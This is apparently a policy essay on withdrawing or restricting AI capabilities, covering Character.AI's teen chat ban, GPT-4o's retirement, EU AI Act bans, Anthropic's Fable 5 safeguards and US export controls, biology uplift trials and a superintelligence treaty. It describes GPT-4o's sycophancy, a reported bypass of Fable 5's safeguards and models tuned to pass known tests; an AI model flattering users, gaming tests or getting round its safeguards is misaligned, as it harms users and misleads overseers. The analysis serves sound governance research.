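Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they had a daily limit that started at two hours and was then lowered, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

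According to the campaign group ParentsTogether, some parents had sued, alleging that the platform contributed to the deaths and sexual exploitation of their children. Regulators had also asked the company how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations with a character can themselves be harmful, filtering out sexual or violent messages will not be enough, and the first premise of a phase-out holds.

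Character.ai offered teenagers other ways to use its characters, including videos, streams and Stories, which let the user choose how a plot develops (TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). These are plausible substitutes for teenagers who used the characters for entertainment, but they do little for those who wanted someone to talk to. The company could hardly have replaced that function without bringing back much of the hazard.

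eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that under-18s can now use only the features without chat. How well this works depends on the age checks, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported were already in question the day after the announcement. While the company was still introducing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age.

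Teenagers who stop chatting on Character.AI can switch to another chatbot, which may be no safer. The company can count the minors who stop, but not those who start elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, hospital records showed which poisons people took after the government banned some pesticides.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from May 2024 to August 2025. Critics objected to its sycophancy, a tendency to please users even when this is bad for them. The problem was worst after an update that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

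OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and could act this quickly because that version was already a working substitute.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and cut off most users without a transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion.

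OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and better support for creative work. It did not mention sycophancy, so the removal was officially an ordinary product decision, regardless of any effect on safety.

The 0.1% may understate demand if it is a share of all users, since the free version no longer offered GPT-4o. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, for example 100,000 if ChatGPT had 100 million users a day.

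Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects its models to other software. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared four days later, leaving an older version from November 2024. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the substitutes for GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

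Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts published up to March 2026. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that chose to use the campaign's hashtag, so they show what campaigners valued but not how many users agreed.

Many of these users said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares GPT-4o with the newest of the three.

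| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The substitute, GPT-5-mini, was better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding harmful advice. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early stages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. On panic attacks, the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

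This is only indirect evidence about the real replacement. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, but OpenAI had moved most users to GPT-5.2. Keeman and Keeman did not score flattery, and ten scripted messages cannot reproduce a relationship a user has built over months.

### The EU ban on emotion inference at work and in education

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has prohibited some practices outright since 2 February 2025. For example, Article 5 forbids social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

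Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives much the same scientific objection as Microsoft did, that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It adds that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, which helps explain why the ban is limited to work and education. A shop may still use such a system on its customers, subject to the Act's other rules.

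Article 5(1)(f) does not mention substitutes. Its exception resembles the necessity criterion of an essential-use test, but the article does not require a company with a genuine safety reason to show that it has no alternative. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 narrow the exception by excluding general monitoring of stress at work.

Lawmakers hardly needed to assess alternatives for most of the banned uses, because a manager can ask employees whether they are unhappy and a teacher can talk to a bored pupil. A test of alternatives would matter more for the permitted uses, where an employer might choose emotion inference even though a less intrusive safety measure would work as well.

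### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images. The European Parliament proposed a ban in March 2026, and EU governments agreed to one in May. Images that people made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had by then caused worldwide outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

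The EU published the final text of its ban on AI nudification tools on 24 July (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026)), and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). Companies had just over four months to comply.

New provisions in the AI Act forbid selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

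The provision on intimate images does not depend on whether alternatives exist, and lawmakers' public reasons for it concerned the victims. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs responsible for the law, said that the apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, mostly women (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Nobody needs a substitute for a product whose function is the harm. The consent condition protects legitimate uses, such as a film scene an actor has agreed to, without a separate exemption procedure.

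General image generators are different because most of what they do is harmless. The ban also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The law therefore requires engineering controls for these products, and the substitute is the same generator with better safeguards.

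On 3 December, one day after the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, and the European Commission is consulting on its guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Enforcement will be harder against anonymous websites outside the EU than against large companies, and no authority can recall an open-weight image model that people have already downloaded.

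### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 5 applies to practices, whichever system someone uses. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission act against a particular general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Where necessary and appropriate, it may request that the provider:

- comply with the Act's duties for such models, for instance on documentation;
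- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

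Article 93 mentions neither substitutes nor a transition period. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would work and what would happen to businesses that depend on the model.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). None of the withdrawals described here resulted from Article 93 of the Act, and the closest parallel to a recall under that article took place in the United States.

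### Cyber capabilities for vetted defenders

Some models can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Defenders need this skill too, and in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to it instead of removing it. The company first gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, and on 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work.

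Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). This is functional substitution applied to individual requests, because the user may still get help, but from a model less capable of doing serious harm.

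The loss of performance also affects legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In biology, the company began with a very broad restriction and spent several weeks working out which harmless uses to exempt. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

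Access for vetted defenders works much like an essential-use exemption, except that Anthropic initially chose the users without the outside review that the Montreal Protocol requires for its exemptions.

### The US export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its weaker Claude models remained available.

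The government was concerned that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a method that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic was right, suspending Fable 5 did little to prevent the behaviour described in the report, because attackers could use other models. Good substitutes are usually a reason to withdraw a hazardous product, but here they were a reason not to, since they were just as useful to the people the government wanted to stop.

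Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders cannot compare it with the government's reasoning because the government has not published the order (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The argument also covers only the bypass described in the report. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities, but that someone probably would eventually. It supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard.

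On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

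A lesser control had therefore replaced the suspension within three weeks. EPA should have looked for a lesser control before banning asbestos, but an emergency may not leave time for that search. The order is secret, so it is impossible to judge whether this was an emergency.

### The cases and the five premises

The table sets each case against the five premises of a phase-out.

| Case | Were lesser controls inadequate? | Did a substitute perform well enough? | Was it safer? | What did the change cost users? | What happened to remaining uses? |
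|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: emotion, gender and age inference | Plausibly, because of misuse | None offered; emotion inference was unreliable | Not applicable | Probably little | Kept in an app for blind people |
| Character.AI: open-ended chat for minors | Plausibly | For entertainment, but not for companionship | Probably | Loss of chat for about 10% of users | No exemption for minors |
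| OpenAI: GPT-4o | OpenAI did not argue this | For most users | Mixed evidence | Little for most, a lot for some | An older version stayed in the API |
| EU: emotion inference at work and in education | Lawmakers thought so | Not part of the legal test | Not part of the legal test | Probably little | Medical and safety exception |
| EU: nudification | Yes for dedicated apps, no for general generators | Generators with safeguards, for lawful images | Yes, if the safeguards work | Little for lawful users | Allowed with consent |
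| Anthropic: cyber capabilities in Fable 5 | No; Anthropic used safeguards and restricted access | A weaker model, for simpler requests | Yes | Some harmless requests blocked | Mythos 5 for vetted defenders |
| US government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed; a new classifier replaced the suspension | Weaker models, for some work | Disputed | Sudden loss of both models | No exemption for the first two weeks |

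## Applying the phase-out criteria to a class of AI capabilities

No company or government in these cases worked through the five premises in order. A regulator that did would need different evidence for each. Detailed help with dangerous biology is a useful test case because developers already treat it as one of the most hazardous capabilities of general-purpose models and it has a plausible substitute. The substitute is to offer the public a model without that knowledge and reserve one that has it for researchers who pass a check.

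### Whether the hazard is serious enough

The first premise depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. People without the model still have textbooks, search engines and videos, so a high score on a biology test does not establish uplift. Some tests are also closer to real work than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates a test of practical virology knowledge as much more informative than WMDP, which has textbook-like questions.

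The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the methods.

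Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This trial is weak evidence against the claim that AI makes biological attacks more likely, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

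An invented example shows why that range matters. Suppose that, without AI, an attack that kills a million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, which averages 10 deaths a year. If AI changed that chance by the same factor as it changed success in the trial, the average would be 14 deaths a year, with a range from 7 to 26. A real attack also requires materials, a motive and ways of avoiding detection, so the factor could be quite different. A regulator also couldn't check the average against mortality records, as it can for a solvent, because nearly all the deaths would come in a single disaster.

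Other evidence suggests more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The tasks were done on a computer, so they did not test whether participants could do the physical laboratory work. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

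The models have also improved since the trial, and developers now worry about skilled teams as well as novices. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It still placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

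These are a company's judgments about its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September version, criticises their reliance on subjective evidence and the lack of third-party review. A regulator would need independent trials with experienced biologists, because a trial with novices cannot show how much a model helps an expert.

The first premise also requires that lesser controls be inadequate. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5, and a regulator could test how often determined users get past the screening. If they rarely succeed, there is little reason to remove the knowledge from a model that runs only on the company's servers. Nobody can enforce screening on an open-weight model, so the premise is much stronger for such models.

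### Whether the substitute performs well enough

The public mostly needs help with symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Fable 5 initially met these needs poorly because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. After the August update, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests.

That weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, is also evidence about the substitute. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that it matches or beats Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. A model can therefore be weaker in a hazardous subject and still do most of what the public wants. But Opus 5 retains some of the hazardous knowledge, so its results do not show how well a model with none would perform.

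Researchers are harder to serve because they often need the same knowledge as an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 still refers questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

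Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. In November Anthropic announced that it had expanded the programme that lets life scientists apply to use Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI offers less restricted models to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" (*Life Science Research Special Access Program*).

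A large university can probably meet such conditions, but a small company or a scientist without an institution may not. To judge whether the substitute works for researchers, a regulator would need to know how many legitimate applicants are refused and how long the others wait. The second premise is well supported for the public, but without those figures it is uncertain for scientists.

### Whether the substitute is safer

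A model that cannot help with dangerous biology is safer in itself, but the net effect also depends on whether its users switch to other models, and which ones. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Most were presumably doing harmless work, but an attacker can switch models too. If the new model has the same knowledge and weaker screening, the switch is a regrettable substitution.

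Suppose 100 people a year look for help with an attack. Removing the knowledge from the public model makes 60 give up, but 35 find another model and 5 get vetted access by deception. Those 5 may be more dangerous than the others, because people who can pass as researchers are more likely to have skills and a laboratory. A regulator would therefore want vetted institutions to control who uses the model and keep records of what users ask it.

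Removing the knowledge from every model would also cause deaths if it slowed vaccine development or the detection of outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes offering advanced models to vetted partners building such defences. A restricted public model combined with vetted access is probably safer than either unrestricted access or complete removal, unless attackers can easily find an equivalent model elsewhere.

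### Cost and the remaining uses

The drawbacks include blocked questions, time spent on applications and research that nobody does. Anthropic reduced the number of blocked questions within two months of Fable 5's release, which resembles the chemical cases in which innovation made compliance cheaper than expected. But Anthropic only had to change the classifier, because the knowledge was still in the model. A developer that removes too much knowledge from the model itself may have to retrain the model.

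Lost medical research may be the largest harm from a phase-out, and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment counts as much as a victim of an attack. As of April 2026, only a few AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs had reached clinical trials, and no fully AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had passed the last stage of testing (Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026)). This limits the loss so far but is weak evidence about later years, so a regulator should estimate the loss again as the technology improves.

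Vetted access also serves as the exemption for remaining uses. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models, while organisations that need its most capable biology model apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. These two levels are a rough version of the second half of an essential-use test, because they separate researchers who can manage with a less specialised model from those who can't.

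The company that sells access also decides who gets it, without the outside review that Montreal Protocol exemptions require. It may approve a profitable customer too easily or refuse a competitor. An independent panel could reduce both problems by setting the criteria, hearing appeals and requiring users to reapply.

### What to decide

The right decision depends mostly on how much uplift the model gives and whether screening works.

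| Reading of the evidence | Premise that fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives attackers little uplift | The hazard is serious enough | Keep the capability and repeat the trials with new models |
| It gives substantial uplift, but screening works | Lesser controls are inadequate, for models on company servers only | Screen those models, offer vetted access, and leave the knowledge out of open-weight models |
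| It gives substantial uplift, and screening fails | None, if vetted access works | Remove the knowledge from all public models |
| An equally capable open-weight model is already available | The substitute reduces harm | Concentrate on other defences, such as laboratory security and vaccines |

The second reading best fits the evidence available in late 2026. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to assume that every novice with a chatbot is a serious threat, but it tested models more than a year older than the current ones. The later judgments concern more capable models and attackers. Those judgments are uncertain, but a company can relax unnecessary screening within a few months, whereas nobody can take back an open-weight release. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a company sells access to a model on its own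 servers.

Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have proposed acting even earlier, by tightening control of the sensitive biological data that developers use for training. This would make it harder to put the knowledge back into a model that lacks it.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

LEDs could replace mercury lamps because lighting a room does not require mercury. In biology, the same piece of knowledge can be both useful and hazardous. A substitute therefore has to limit use of that knowledge to approved people, which depends more on security checks than on engineering.

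Old fluorescent lamps also burn out and CFCs slowly break down, but a copy of a model works as well after ten years as on the first day. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also creates many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deletes them all, it has no reliable way to prove this to another country.

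Restricting the best closed models may not help for long, because open-weight models are close behind. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure covers biology, where the gap could be wider if developers filter their training data. But if the gap in biology were similar, a three-year transition period, like the one Sri Lanka used for some pesticides, would be far too long.

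Falling prices add to the problem because cost stops being a barrier to misuse much sooner than it did with most hazardous products. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

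Competitors and armed forces may also want the capability itself. CFCs in hairspray had no military use, but several governments probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes, according to a US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites. *What does it take to ban a thing?* (2023) argues that countries gave up chemical weapons largely because they worked poorly in battle, and have been less willing to give up effective weapons. A company that gives up a valuable AI capability may lose customers to a rival, whereas DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs.

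Some of the comparison still holds, because the most capable models depend on physical equipment. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that governments can control physical assets much more easily than information. Rules like those for nuclear material may suit AI that poses grave risks and needs scarce, traceable equipment. If dangerous AI is widely accessible, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better precedent. Training a leading model is closer to the nuclear case, while running a downloaded biology model is closer to genetic engineering.

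### Defining a ban by outcome or by threshold

A legal ban must define what it covers. It can do this by outcome, for example by prohibiting any model that could lead to a pandemic or human extinction. This covers dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, and courts already apply vague terms such as "reasonable" in other areas of law.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) objects to such definitions because nobody can prove the outcome until it has happened. It recommends setting measurable thresholds for the capabilities that lead to that outcome and holding a company liable as soon as it crosses one. Nuclear safeguards, for instance, treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, so inspectors do not have to prove that anyone intended to build a bomb.

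A limit on an AI capability is hard to apply because a capability can't be weighed like a hazardous substance. Suppose a law banned public models that more than double a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 times is below that limit, but their uncertainty interval extends above it, so the company and the regulator could both cite the trial in their favor. By the time a larger trial had finished, the company would probably be selling a newer model.

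Companies can also adjust a model to pass a known test without making it much safer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes an update to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Such an update may well be an improvement, but a company should not be able to change a legal limit by itself.

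A law could combine the two approaches by stating the outcome it aims to prevent and letting a regulator set and revise the tests. A model that scored above a low threshold on a quick test would count as hazardous unless its developer produced better evidence that it was not, such as results from a laboratory trial. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as REACH does with applicants, and let the regulator act before anyone had measured the uplift precisely.

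### A ban on superintelligence

Some proposed bans cover much more than one area of knowledge. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

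Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for this purpose, led by the United States and China. It measures training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a computer performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
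| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under the five premises, the hazard is human extinction and the substitute is the AI that people already have. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, a risk they consider unacceptable. They acknowledge that their plan would give up benefits, impose costs on industry and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. But they argue that nobody could recover from extinction.

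The weakest point is the 10% estimate, because it is a judgment about systems that do not yet exist and experts disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably reject the treaty. But observation cannot settle the disagreement in time if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. Existing AI is also an incomplete substitute, since it cannot provide the discoveries that people hope to get from a more capable system.

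A fixed limit on training compute would weaken as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would need less than the limit of 10²⁴ in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. The treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which is harder to monitor than large data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could count chips in known data centres immediately, but that most other verification methods needed years of development.

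### Rules on use and the option to restrain

At the other extreme, governments could allow every capability and prohibit only harmful uses. This keeps all the benefits and penalizes only wrongdoers. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach, because Article 5 forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but not to develop them. Rules on use work well when victims notice the harm, courts can identify the culprit and compensation is possible. They protect poorly against a pandemic, because punishment would come too late and some attackers do not expect to survive.

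Barnett proposes a middle course in which governments prepare to restrain AI without deciding to do so yet. They would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and build contacts between rival powers. The case for acting early is that some changes, unlike a subsidy or a law, are nearly impossible to reverse. Once people know a better training method, or thousands have copied a model, a government cannot take it back.

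Barnett describes the costs of these measures as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy, but less so for limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would then depend on large cloud companies. Monitoring could also help a government spy on its citizens or competitors. Still, the discovery of illegal CFC-11 production supports monitoring before any violation occurs. Barnett also warns that there is no clear point of no return, so governments that wait for an obvious signal may wait too long.

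Governments have held back powerful technologies before, though some people consider phasing out AI capabilities futile because they believe this has never happened. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but according to Vermeer only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Governments also gave up radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. Technologies that nobody built leave few traces, so people probably underestimate how often restraint has worked.

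These cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but they give little indication of how likely it is for AI. Some of the abandoned projects were expensive, impractical or of doubtful military value, and most had a single government owner that could cancel them. AI companies, by contrast, are numerous and earn money from each incremental improvement.

### Planning a fallback before a withdrawal

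Any government restriction will be easier to carry out if users have another model ready. When the US order suspended Fable 5, users could turn to weaker Claude models but had no time to test them on their own work. A planned fallback would let a regulator act quickly in an emergency without forcing users to improvise.

Before a widely used model goes on sale, its developer could name a fallback and show that:

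- it lacks the capability most likely to cause a withdrawal;
- it performs the main jobs acceptably, with known error rates;
- the company has enough computing capacity to move users to it;
- important customers have practised the switch.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records and finds that 1% of its summaries contain serious mistakes, compared with 3% for the fallback. The hospital can decide in advance to have doctors check every summary after a switch, or to stop using AI for the most difficult cases. If it discovers the difference only on the day the model is withdrawn, it may have to choose between using unsafe summaries and having none.

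Keeping a backup model ready costs money, and a backup from the same developer may share the original's flaw. Hospitals, power companies and other critical users may therefore need a backup from a different supplier, or a way of working without AI. Smaller users could manage with advance notice and a copy of their data.

A fallback also affects whether a government will use its powers. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as people come to depend on AI, so he favours letting them keep existing systems. If a withdrawal would shut down hospitals, officials will hesitate even when the danger is real, and the developer will have a strong argument for delay.
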